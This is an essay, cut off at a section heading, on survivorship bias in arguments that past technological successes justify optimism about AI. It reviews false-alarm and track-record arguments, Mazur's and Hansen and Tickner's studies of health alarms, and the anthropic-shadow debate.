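# Survivorship bias in arguments from past technological successes to optimism about AI

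## The argument from past successes

Many people who are hopeful about artificial intelligence (AI) argue from history. They say that earlier technologies also frightened people or did damage, and that societies survived: the ozone layer is recovering, computers kept working on 1 January 2000, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. They conclude that societies will probably survive AI too, though its feared harms range from fraud and cyberattacks to the loss of human control over very capable systems. The usual objection is survivorship bias. People remember and cite the dangers that ended well and overlook those that ended badly, so the examples make the record look better than it was.

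People still appeal to history. The headline of Schlott's *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (2026), a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, continues "But History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse".

### Two arguments from history

That headline could introduce either of two arguments, which writers often run together.

According to the false-alarm argument, people were wrong to fear earlier technologies, so the fear of AI is probably wrong too. Mueller (2026) gives a current version in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, which collects old prophecies. For example, a British prime minister warned that the next war would wipe out European civilization, and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Mueller sees talk of a 10 percent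 chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade as the latest of these prophecies.

The track-record argument is that the dangers of earlier technologies were real, people brought them under control, and they will probably do the same with AI. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, concedes that AI's risks "will be real" but holds that they are manageable, as those of every important technology have been, through "evolving rules, practices, and system refinements".

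The false-alarm argument and the track-record argument need different evidence. The first depends on how many past warnings later evidence refuted and how many it confirmed. The second depends on how many of the real dangers people controlled. No single case can support both arguments. Stopping ozone depletion, for example, was an achievement only because the depletion was real, so the case cannot also count as a false alarm.

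In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker separates threats that are "figments of cultural and historical pessimism" from genuine "problems to be solved". He puts the year 2000 computer bug and annihilation by AI among the figments, and cites atmospheric nuclear testing and the ozone hole as global problems that the world has dealt with. Mueller is less careful about this distinction. After listing the failed prophecies, he endorses a *New York Times* editorial's claim that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." But if restraint kept the peace, the people who feared nuclear war were worried about a real danger, not a delusion. On a more charitable reading, history refuted only Morgenthau's further claim that nothing could be done. That reading belongs to the track-record argument, and it gives no reason to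 think the danger was small.

Counting false alarms as dangers overcome inflates the success rate. Suppose that of 100 warnings, 70 are false alarms and 30 are true, and that people manage 18 of the 30 real dangers. The success rate on real dangers is then 60%. If someone counts ten of the false alarms as dangers overcome because nothing bad happened, the rate rises to 28 out of 40, or 70%, even though people still managed only 18 real dangers.

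### The track-record argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People usually managed the hard technological risks of the past. (A hard technological risk is a danger of large-scale harm that human technology creates, and whose control takes technical work, cooperation between rival parties, or both.)
2. AI is a risk of that kind.
3. So people will probably manage AI.

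Few writers state the argument so baldly. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, came close in *My techno-optimism*, an essay answering a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin wrote that one generation of technology, "version N", often creates a problem that the next, "version N+1", then solves. He immediately added that this takes deliberate effort, giving the example of the ozone layer, which is recovering because "we made it recover" through an international treaty.

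Some people who are quite worried about AI also cite past technological successes. In 2018, one writer on AI safety made a list for friends of reasons not to be extremely pessimistic, and published it three years later. It opens with the claim that humanity has "a remarkably good record" at solving technical problems and that engineers have often reached goals that had looked crazy.

The most developed case for treating AI like earlier technologies is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They draw on "lessons from past technological revolutions" and stress "continuity between the past and the future trajectory of AI", but they do not infer that all will be well. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they deny that "normal" means AI needs no attention.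 In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative, say that institutions need serious reform, and describe resilience as the most neglected defence. Narayanan and Kapoor do, however, share the simpler argument's second premise.

The trouble with the first premise starts with the word "managed". Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, sums up the historical pattern that Narayanan and Kapoor describe: a new technology goes through "an early period of safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as in American meatpacking and coal mining. Whether that is a success depends on how much harm came before the rules did. Pinker also counts it in humanity's favour that the world survived Stalin and Mao with nuclear weapons, and survival may owe as much to luck as to control. A usable record needs finer scores than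 "managed" and "not managed". Four outcome categories will do for real dangers:

- Prevented: people controlled the danger before it did major harm.
- Ended late: people controlled it after it had done major harm.
- Unresolved: the matter is still open.
- Failed: it did major harm, and nobody brought it under control.

The success rate can depend heavily on what counts as success. In an imaginary list of 20 dangers, 4 were prevented, 6 were ended late, 5 are unresolved and 5 ended in failure. Counting only prevention as success gives a rate of 20%. Counting late control as well gives 50%, and then leaving out the unresolved cases gives 67%. For AI, the strict count matters most to people who fear a harm that leaves no chance to recover. One reader of Buterin's essay objected that smog, acid rain and the ozone hole had all existed for years before anyone fixed them, while a version N that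 killed everyone quickly would leave nobody to build version N+1.

The second premise is a claim about a reference class, the set of past cases that someone considers similar enough to a new case to use in estimating its odds. The base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. If people had controlled 12 of 20 comparable dangers, the base rate of control would be 60%, and a person who knew nothing else about the next danger could reasonably start with a 60% estimate that people would control it.

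Optimists disagree about which past successes to compare AI with. ITIF compares it with electricity, motor transport, telecommunications and computing. Buterin compares it with pollutants that took treaties or public campaigns to control. The 2018 list compares making AI safe with the moon landing, as something a single project could achieve regardless of what the rest of the world did. A good record in one of these classes is weak evidence about the others, since a space programme, unlike a treaty, doesn't need its rivals' consent.

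Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason for their choice. They argue in the guide that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that a long chain of causes runs from a more capable system to an effect on society, which gives institutions many points at which to step in. If that is right, the controls that worked on earlier technologies can be applied to AI at those points. The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* (2026) grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude from this that AI is "normal". Thompson worries about AI systems that build better AI systems, and notes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". ITIF's essay accepts that if AI really is a technology like none before, the past is "much less reassuring".

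Even if both premises hold, the conclusion is only a starting estimate, which direct evidence about AI should raise or lower. Pinker is sceptical of putting numbers on such risks at all. He writes that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so a stated probability of a rare catastrophe mostly reflects the speaker's confidence. The same caution applies when an optimist says that AI will probably go well.

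### How cases go missing

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by only the members that passed a selection. Investment funds are a well-measured example. Companies close their failing funds or merge them into better ones, so an investor who averages the funds on sale today averages only the survivors. The economists Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) avoided this by fixing their list of funds before looking at the results. They took every American mutual fund that existed at the end of 1976 and followed all of them, including those that later disappeared. They estimated that looking only at survivors overstated risk-adjusted returns by 0.9% a year.

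Nobody keeps such a register of technological dangers, and cases can drop out of the record in at least four ways.

The most drastic is that nobody survives to record them. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no historians, so every history that anyone can read comes from a world where it had not yet happened. (Researchers call the supposed gap the anthropic shadow, and dispute how much it matters.)

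Concealment is a more ordinary problem. The company, laboratory or ministry responsible for a harm often holds the only records of it and has reasons to keep them secret. People forget other cases. The historian Susan Mumm has described how her colleagues study organisations that still exist, such as the Women's Institute, more than those that closed, because the surviving ones have archives. Something similar presumably happens to a failed safety campaign, which leaves no agency behind to commemorate it.

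Finally, people can leave a well-known harm out of the count by classifying it under another heading. ITIF mentions safety, pollution, traffic and climate change as "serious challenges" that came with the great technologies, and then judges the balance "overwhelmingly positive". That may well be right about overall harms and benefits, but working out how often people controlled the dangers requires counting climate change as a separate case and scoring it.

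### How far selective citation can shift the rate

Suppose that people successfully manage 40% of hard technological risks, and that writers later cite half of the successes but only one failure in ten. Out of 100 risks, there are 40 successes, of which writers cite 20, and 60 failures, of which they cite 6. A reader who sees only these 26 cases sees a success rate of about 77%, even though people failed to manage most of the risks.

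In general, if *p* is the true share of successes, *s* the chance that someone cites a success and *f* the chance that someone cites a failure, then

share of successes among cited cases = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Only the ratio of *s* to *f* matters. Selective citation multiplies the odds of success by that ratio, here by five, from 40:60 to 200:60. Collecting more examples in the same way does not help, because a longer list only settles more firmly on 77%. To get back to the true rate a reader has to know the ratio, and the answer is very sensitive to it:

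| Chance of citing a success, relative to a failure | True success rate behind a list that shows 77% |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 87% |
| Equal | 77% |
| Twice as high | 62.5% |
| Five times as high | 40% |
| Ten times as high | 25% |

The figures of one half and one tenth are invented. Measuring the real ones would require a full list of dangers, cited and uncited, and anyone with that list could calculate the success rate directly.

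### What the objection leaves standing

The survivorship objection removes a reason to believe that people usually manage such dangers, but it is not evidence that they usually fail. If people in fact managed 80% of them, the same citing habits would produce a list with 95% successes, so one would expect a list made up almost entirely of successes whether the actual record was good or middling.

The selection may not always favour success. Pinker argues that estimates of catastrophe are too high because vivid and negative events come to mind most easily, which would put the true ratio nearer the top of the table. Successful prevention can also be overlooked, because a danger that people averted may later look as if it had never been real (the preparedness paradox).

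Survivorship bias does not undermine some appeals to history because they claim only that success is possible, not that it is frequent. One genuine success is enough to support Pinker's statement that "unsolved does not mean unsolvable", however many failures go unmentioned. The *Times* editorial similarly says that society "can" restrain an innovation once it decides to, which leaves open how often it decides. The 2018 list applies the same reasoning to technical problems, where a single working solution makes ten thousand failed attempts irrelevant. This reasoning is fair when failed attempts do little harm, but with a dangerous technology a failed attempt may itself be the disaster, so the failures must be counted. The list's author called such one-sided lists "blatantly filtered evidence".

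The objection therefore applies to the words "usually" and "probably". Checking whether they are justified requires a sampling frame, a source from which researchers draw cases before looking at how they turned out. Elton, Gruber and Blake did this with the funds of 1976.

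## Whether fears of new technology are usually exaggerated

The false-alarm argument needs a count of past warnings, but most people who make it give examples instead. Researchers have reviewed two collections of old alarms, mostly about health and the environment, and neither provides much evidence that such fears are usually wrong.

### The argument from overestimation

In 2023 two optimists about AI argued from past examples. Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World* traced the fear that technology will destroy its makers back to the myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. Andreessen wrote that fire can burn down a city, but it also kept people warm and became a foundation of civilization. In a public debate, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church thought printing would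 make it lose control of dogma, and that people once said nobody could breathe on a train going 50 km/h. When the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself, LeCun replied that people had said the same of computers fifty years earlier.

One critic of Andreessen and LeCun spelled out what the examples seem meant to prove, and called it the argument from overestimation:

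1. People usually overestimate the risks of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. So people probably overestimate the risks of AI.

The critic objects that the examples suffer from survivorship bias. People still use fire, writing, printing, trains and computers, and people tend to keep using technologies that turned out safe. The examples leave out airships, which critics rightly called a dangerous way to carry passengers, and the food additives that turned out to cause cancer. They therefore support only a weaker premise, that people overestimate the risks of technologies that later prove safe. Applying that premise to AI requires already knowing that AI is safe, so the critic concludes that the argument begs the question.

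The first premise lacks support, but it could still be true, and someone with a representative list of warnings could show that it is. The critic doubts that it is true because, if most inventions were safe from the start, it would be hard to explain why anyone set up regulators. But a society would want regulators even if only one invention in ten were dangerous.

A reader of the critic's essay made a better reply, pointing out that many of these technologies were dangerous and that people made them safe by trial and error. Engines caught fire many times before engineers learned to build in firewalls and fire suppression. Electricity has a similar history. In New York in 1889, a lineman named John Feeks was electrocuted in full view of the street by what was supposed to be a low-voltage telegraph wire. After a series of such deaths, the public demanded that the companies bury their cables,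 and that fear does not seem exaggerated.

This reply is good history, but it undermines the argument it was meant to defend. If engines and overhead wires were dangerous until people fixed them, then the people who warned about them were right, and the examples support the track-record argument instead. The reader also openly acknowledged that trial and error will work for AI only if people can notice a serious mistake and recover from it, which people who fear losing control of AI doubt. The critic answered that one could just as easily start from airships and conclude that AI will be unsafe and impossible to fix.

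### Coffee, looms and the end of the world

Another version of the argument is that people once feared coffee, it turned out to be fine, and so AI will be fine. A blogger who worries about AI risk tried to find a reading of this "coffeepocalypse" argument that made sense, and mostly failed. The example may be meant to show that warnings can be wrong, but that would refute only people who are completely certain of disaster, and few are. Or it may be meant to remind listeners of other panics they have heard of, but that works only if needless panics are more common than ignored dangers. The blogger thought that nobody had shown this and that it might be impossible to show.

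How much a single false alarm reveals about past alarms in general depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose a listener does not know whether 80% of past alarms were false or only 20%. If the speaker picks one alarm at random, it is four times as likely to be false in the first case as in the second, so a false alarm is evidence for the first. If the speaker instead searches through 20 alarms for a false one, the search will almost certainly succeed if 80% were false, and will still succeed about 99% of the time if only 20% were. An example found this way should hardly change the listener's mind.

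The blogger admitted to having liked the same kind of argument from the other side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows that experts can be wrong to call something impossible, but that was already well known.

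Some of the old warnings were also less foolish than they sound. In the essay *The Doomers Were Right* (2025), the blogger algon33 reviewed the usual examples and argued that most of the warnings had come true. Coffee houses did foster revolution, as kings had feared. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and people who had books stopped memorizing epic poems. (LeCun's example of the Church and the printing press also fits, since printing helped the Reformation spread.) algon33 conceded that the warnings got many details wrong, that the worst predicted harms never happened, and that the benefits had probably outweighed the losses.

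Readers objected that the essay swaps one prediction for another. The claim that coffee houses would destroy society was much larger than the claim that rebels would meet in them, and only the smaller one came true, which does not vindicate the larger. The objection seems right, but it applies equally to optimists, who cannot discredit a prediction of catastrophe by citing a modest warning that proved false.

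Optimists sometimes treat modest fears as if they had been apocalyptic. Sarah Guo, who founded the venture capital firm Conviction, told a *New York Times* conference that people had once expected trains, electricity and much else to end the world. A writer on AI safety looked for such predictions and found none. Victorian doctors did speculate that the shaking of trains might injure the brain and cause fits of madness, and railway by-laws put "insane persons" in a separate carriage, but nobody seems to have suggested that trains could end the world. The closest match was a 2008 lawsuit by a man in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. He said it would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, while physicists were almost unanimous that it was safe. The search was informal and the writer had a side in the debate, so it may have missed examples, but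 the burden of producing them was on Guo.

Another writer on AI risk proposed surveying past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe to society. For each claim, researchers would record in a spreadsheet whether people who worked on the technology shared the fear, and whether the claim could have survived serious scrutiny at the time. The writer had asked several people in AI safety about such a dataset without hearing of one, and suggested spending up to $20,000 to have researchers make it in about two months. Readers suggested including the fear in the early 2000s of "grey goo", or runaway self-copying nanomachines.

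Without those two columns, a letter to a newspaper about bicycles and a warning from nuclear physicists would each count as one alarm.

### Mazur's 31 health alarms

The best data are about less dramatic dangers. Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) looks back at 31 public alarms from 1948 to 1971 about the health risks of technologies such as water fluoridation, the pesticide DDT, the sweetener cyclamate, nuclear weapons testing and the contraceptive pill.

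Mazur took the alarms from a collection that another researcher, Edward Lawless, published in 1977, rather than picking them from memory. Lawless's team started with more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology worried part of the public, and chose 45 of them for detailed study. That gave Mazur something close to a sampling frame. Lawless fixed the list while many of the scientific disputes were still open, decades before Mazur scored it.

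Mazur then judged each alarm against some 30 years of further research. He knew this was open to challenge, because experts on opposite sides of such disputes often keep disagreeing, and some scholars would call any verdict political. He answered that scientists do eventually agree on a wide range of hazards. They now agree, for example, that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone, and the research does not support the claim that power lines noticeably increase leukaemia.

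Mazur found that 18 of the 31 warnings (58%) were valid, according to a review of the book in the magazine Resources. If the 31 were a random sample of all such warnings, the 95% interval for the share that were valid would run from about 41% to 74%. The sample is therefore too small to show whether slightly more or slightly fewer than half of such warnings were valid, but it is evidence against the idea that valid warnings were rare. If only a third of all such warnings had been valid, a random sample of 31 would contain 18 or more valid ones about once in 250 tries.

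By contrast, the American Council on Science and Health, which campaigns against what it considers unscientific health scares, said in its press release *Five Decades of Health Panics Surveyed by Science Group* (2004) that such panics are "almost never based on good scientific evidence". The two findings can both be accurate, because the council was surveying "panics". People seldom call an alarm a panic once it has turned out to be true, so a survey of panics leaves out most of the true warnings.

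Mazur's sample also has gaps. Lawless meant his 45 cases to be representative but did not choose them by strict criteria. He left out transport accidents, industrial fires, mine disasters and other workplace dangers, where the harm is seldom in doubt. He also included only alarms that reached the popular press, so the list omits warnings that scientists published and everyone ignored. Nobody knows whether more of those warnings were true or false.

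Mazur's categories also don't match the first premise of the argument from overestimation, which is about exaggeration. Mazur sorted warnings into true and false, and a true warning can still be exaggerated. Someone who says that a chemical will kill a million people when it will kill a thousand has identified a real danger but overestimated it a thousandfold. The 18 valid warnings could include several like that. And since nearly all the alarms were about ordinary threats to health, they provide little evidence of how often people are right when they warn of the end of civilization.

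Mazur mainly wanted to know whether people could have told the true warnings from the false ones at the time. He found that the source mattered most. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognized institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news was not already full of other health scares. Warnings that journalists or campaigners had pushed hard were no more or less likely to be true than those that got routine coverage.

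These are useful hints, but Mazur found the patterns in the same 31 cases he used to illustrate them, and some would probably weaken in a fresh sample. Even the original sample had exceptions, such as Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* turned the public against DDT. Her warning would have looked doubtful on Mazur's two tests, because she wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and her readers remembered both a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide. Warnings about AI also get a mixed result. Many come from leading researchers in the field, but they appear in open letters and campaigns as well as research papers, and the news is already full of alarm about AI.

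### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

A larger study appears at first to show that false alarms are very rare. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) tested the criticism that the precautionary principle leads governments to regulate dangers that do not exist. The principle is that authorities should sometimes act against a suspected danger before it is fully proven. The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, of which they accepted four as genuine.

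Hansen and Tickner, two of the three researchers, retold the study for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if it met two conditions. First, an authority must have suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Second, later evidence must have given at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the risk. They borrowed that phrase from a scale used in climate science, where it means 67% confidence or more. To apply the test, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and only then at individual studies.

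They sorted the other 84 cases by the reason for rejecting them. Their list of cases adds up as follows:

| Category | Cases | Why a case falls here | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | A hazard exists, and so does exposure to it | Acid rain |
| The jury is still out | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or in dispute | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No authority acted on the alarm | MMR vaccine and autism |
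| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The critics overlooked another harm from the same source | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk would increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | An authority acted, and the risk proved not to exist | Saccharin |

Only two of the four false positives were fears of technology; the other two were fears of natural diseases. In 1977 the US Congress required warning labels on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, through a mechanism that scientists now think does not operate in people. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of irradiated bacon in 1968, after studies found ill effects in animals, and approved no new uses of food irradiation for many years. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. Of the two diseases, a corn blight returned in 1971 but did much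 less damage than the US Department of Agriculture had expected. The other was swine flu, which broke out among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey in 1976 and killed one of them. President Ford ordered vaccine for the whole American population, but the epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme over a possible link to a rare nerve disease after about 40 million people had been vaccinated.

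Hansen and Tickner defend most of these decisions as reasonable at the time. Nobody in 1977 could have known that the rat results would not carry over to humans, and the virus at Fort Dix resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. If officials accurately estimate a one-in-five chance of an epidemic, no epidemic will follow four times out of five, but a tally of true and false alarms counts all four of those warnings as mistakes.

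### Disputed verdicts

Some of the verdicts look doubtful. Hansen and Tickner list the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate (MSG) as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration classes it as generally safe and there is only weak evidence that it causes more than mild, passing symptoms. A few other verdicts seem to understate the risk. They put BSE, or mad cow disease, and its fatal human form under "the jury is still out", although scientists had long accepted that people caught the human form from infected beef.

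Labeling a past fear a "real risk" does not show whether a particular prediction was exaggerated. For example, critics had said that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. An official American assessment in 1996 found damage to some highly sensitive forests, especially spruce and fir at high altitude, but also reported that most forests were not known to have suffered. "Real risk" is a fair label for acid rain, even though a prediction that forests would die across the whole country would have been exaggerated.

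The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox raised a broader objection in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), published the same year as the original study. He praised the idea of checking the record but argued that the researchers had called many risks "real" without evidence of harm. For instance, they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values, and the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. He wrote that even a nonexistent risk could count as real by these standards, which might explain why they had found so few false positives.

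In their 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that sorting the 88 cases involves judgement and that other researchers might arrive at different totals. They set out their criteria so that others can repeat the work, and say the large number of cases makes them confident in the main finding. Publishing the criteria helps, but the number of cases is a weaker defence, because a criterion that is too generous will be too generous in every case.

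The standards are also lopsided, because the researchers called a risk false only when they were highly confident that there was no harm, and otherwise left the case open. Mazur's standard must have been looser. Hansen and Tickner cite his book as a source for seven of the 88 cases but accept none of them as a false positive. They classify the cranberry scare of 1959 as undecided, while the review in Resources calls it a false alarm.

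### Why four in 88 is not the false-alarm rate

Dividing 4 by 88 does not show that fewer than 5% of warnings turn out to be false, because the calculation uses the wrong definition of a false alarm and an unsuitable list.

The definition leaves out false alarms that no authority acted on, including one of the best known of recent decades, the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Hansen and Tickner agree that the evidence does not support the claim and that vaccination fell in Britain because of it. Because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, the case counts as an unregulated alarm. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of over-regulation, but a study of whether the public's fears are exaggerated should include it. The same category includes the alarm about coffee and pancreatic cancer and, confusingly, the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did cause serious infections.

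Excluding the undecided cases and comparing only the 4 false positives with the 28 real risks gives a false share of 12.5%. Adding all 11 unregulated alarms to the false positives raises it to 35%, which is somewhat too high because it counts cases like the Dalkon Shield as false. The choice of definition alone can multiply the answer by seven or more.

No choice of definition can fix the list, though, because most of the 88 cases came from a handful of books by people who were arguing that society worries too much. The largest contributor was the American Council on Science and Health, whose *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* is a source for 28 of them. The list leaves out warnings that everybody accepts, such as the one about thalidomide, and minor scares that the critics forgot. A false-alarm rate calculated from it therefore can't be applied to warnings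 in general.

The study does show that the critics' examples were often poor. By the researchers' standards, at least 28 of the 88 alleged false alarms were about real risks, including ozone depletion, global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Even if Cox is right about half of those, optimists should check such examples before repeating them.

Hansen and Tickner go further and say that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", which are real dangers that authorities failed to act on. They did not count false negatives, so their data cannot support this claim. The European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies in 2001, all about unheeded warnings. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. Each group found many examples of the mistake it was looking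 for, so comparing the collection of missed dangers with the collection of needless scares cannot show which mistake is more common.

### True warnings and managed dangers

Even if Mazur's 58% were exactly right, an optimist or a pessimist would also need to know how often people manage the dangers that turn out to be real. The chance that a warning leads to uncontrolled harm is the share of warnings that are true multiplied by the share of real dangers that people fail to manage. If 58% of warnings are true and people manage nine out of ten real dangers, about 6% of warnings lead to uncontrolled harm. If only 20% of warnings are true but people manage just one real danger in ten, 18% do, about three times as many despite the larger share of false alarms.

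Neither Mazur's total nor the 88 cases can provide that second number. Thalidomide counts as a true warning, but the companies selling it in West Germany and Britain withdrew it only after it had harmed thousands of children. In a tally of true and false alarms, it counts the same as a danger that people stopped before anyone was hurt.

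## What survival so far shows about extinction and nuclear war

Unlike thalidomide, whose victims doctors could count, a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Some researchers think this makes history look safer than it was, even to someone who has read every surviving record, while others think it makes no difference. The debate began with asteroids and volcanoes, but the answer also affects one of the optimists' favourite examples, the absence of nuclear war since August 1945.

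### The anthropic shadow

Geologists estimate the risk of asteroid impacts partly by counting and dating craters. They will never find a crater from a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years, because humans would not exist today if one had. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the missing crater therefore does not show that such asteroids are rare. They call this kind of gap in the record an anthropic shadow, and conclude that people who rely on the historical record systematically underestimate the risk of the catastrophes it hides.

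Their simplest model has two numbers. *P* is the chance that a catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, happens in a given period, and *Q* is the chance that humans survive it. Humans are still there at the end if there was no catastrophe (probability 1 − *P*) or if there was one and they survived (probability *PQ*). Among the histories that leave observers, the share with a catastrophe in them is therefore

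*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

Dividing the true chance *P* by this share gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter:

η = (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*.

In their example *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1. Out of 100 such planets, 50 have no eruption, 5 have an eruption and survivors, and 45 have an eruption that kills everyone. Only 5 of the 55 planets that still have people, or one in 11, have had an eruption, although the true chance was one in two. Ćirković and colleagues therefore put η at 5.5, meaning that the real probability is 5.5 times the initial estimate. As *Q* approaches zero, η grows without limit. They conclude that historical estimates deserve "no confidence" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

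Ćirković and colleagues limit the claim to hazards whose frequency people estimate mainly from the Earth's own past. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole by studying the rest of the galaxy, so the anthropic shadow hardly affects that estimate. Ćirković and colleagues also concentrate on natural dangers, and say that people can seldom learn much from deep history about those that humans create.

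Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had already made a starker version of the argument in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* They say that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years gives a false sense of security about how rarely events sterilize whole planets. Even if such events typically happened every 10,000 years, anyone able to think about the question would be living on a planet that had so far escaped them.

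Tegmark and Bostrom then used evidence that avoids survivorship bias, the age of the Earth. If sterilizing events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, because few regions of space would stay unharmed for long. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated from this, with 99.9% confidence, that such events strike a given planet at most about once in a billion years. They added that the limit does not apply to disasters that depend on human technology, such as nuclear annihilation.

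### Thomas's reply

The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the formula but denies that it reveals a bias. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues in three steps:

1. Life has survived for a long time, and this is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare.
2. If one takes survival for granted, the record is evidence that the true rate is higher than the observed rate.
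3. These two effects cancel out, so the observed rate is a good guide after all, provided the record is long enough.

An invented example shows the cancellation. As before, nine eruptions in ten are fatal to humanity. A historian wants to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is one in two (the high rate) or one in 11 (the low rate). The historian finds one eruption in the past 11 periods.

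| Evidence | Rate it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are still alive after 11 periods | Low | 281 to 1 |
| Given that they are alive, there was one eruption | High | 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | Low | 72 to 1 |

The historian would get the same 72 to 1 if eruptions never killed anyone. Ćirković and colleagues' factor of 5.5 comes from the second row alone. Thomas compares this to a doctor who takes a test result seriously but forgets to ask how common the disease is.

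Thomas explains why the effects cancel with a story about a dog. Jacob flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. Each time his dog Gemma sees heads, there is a known chance that she barks, but she never does. If Jacob had not been watching the coin, her silence would suggest few heads. But he has counted the heads, so he learns nothing more from her silence and should trust his count. Similarly, once a historian knows how many eruptions there were, the chance that humanity survived them all depends only on how deadly eruptions are, not on how often they happen.

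Thomas uses a second story to answer the objection that Jacob would still have been there if Gemma had barked, whereas a fatal eruption would have left no historian. Jill is a Martian whose planet has no dangerous volcanoes, and she studies the history of the Earth, where Jack lives. She could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died, so she can take the record at face value. Jack has the same record and the same background knowledge. Thomas concludes that Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill, even though he could never have seen a fatal eruption in his own past.

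Ordinary survivorship bias is still real, and Thomas uses people who live to 100 to show when it arises. David looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence for the diet, because David could have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence. The 1976 list of mutual funds was useful for the same reason. On Thomas's analysis, humanity is more like the young people, because nobody searched through many planets and picked the Earth because its people were alive.

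He makes a similar reply to Tegmark and Bostrom, who used the late formation of the Earth as evidence but set aside the fact that nothing had destroyed it since. Including that fact raises the lower bound on the typical time between sterilizing events from 2.5 billion years to 4.5 billion, at 95% confidence.

### Assumptions about observers

Thomas's argument depends on treating one's own survival as evidence like any other. Jack knows that he is Jack, which Jill does not know. Thomas thinks this can't matter, because once Jack and Jill have pooled everything else they know, "I am Jack" is equally likely at every eruption rate.

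A harder problem is that eruptions affect how many people ever live, while coin flips normally do not. Thomas imagines someone who knows a great deal about the world but not which person in it they are. If a chance event affects the size of the population, this person cannot match their expectations to the known odds both before and after learning who they are. Some philosophers would match the odds before, but Thomas prefers to match them after, since otherwise even ordinary reasoning about coins would depend on how each flip affected the number of people in the world. He expects this choice to be controversial.

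People who want to keep the anthropic shadow have two main options. One is to say that survival is never evidence, because nobody could have observed the alternative. An earlier critic of the shadow tested this idea with a thought experiment about Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks a gun at random, pulls the trigger and lives. If survival were no evidence, the player should be equally happy to use either gun in the second round. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000 games.

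The other option is to suppose that there are many inhabited worlds. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* applies this idea to nuclear weapons and argues that it undermines the inference from survival to a low risk. With enough worlds, some would escape nuclear war even if the risk were high, and their inhabitants would all look back on a past without one. However, this restores the shadow only if people should think of themselves as randomly chosen from the observers alive at the same stage of their planet's history, and not from a group that also includes people who lived earlier. Nobody has given a convincing reason for using the narrower group, so Thomas seems to have the better argument.

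### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

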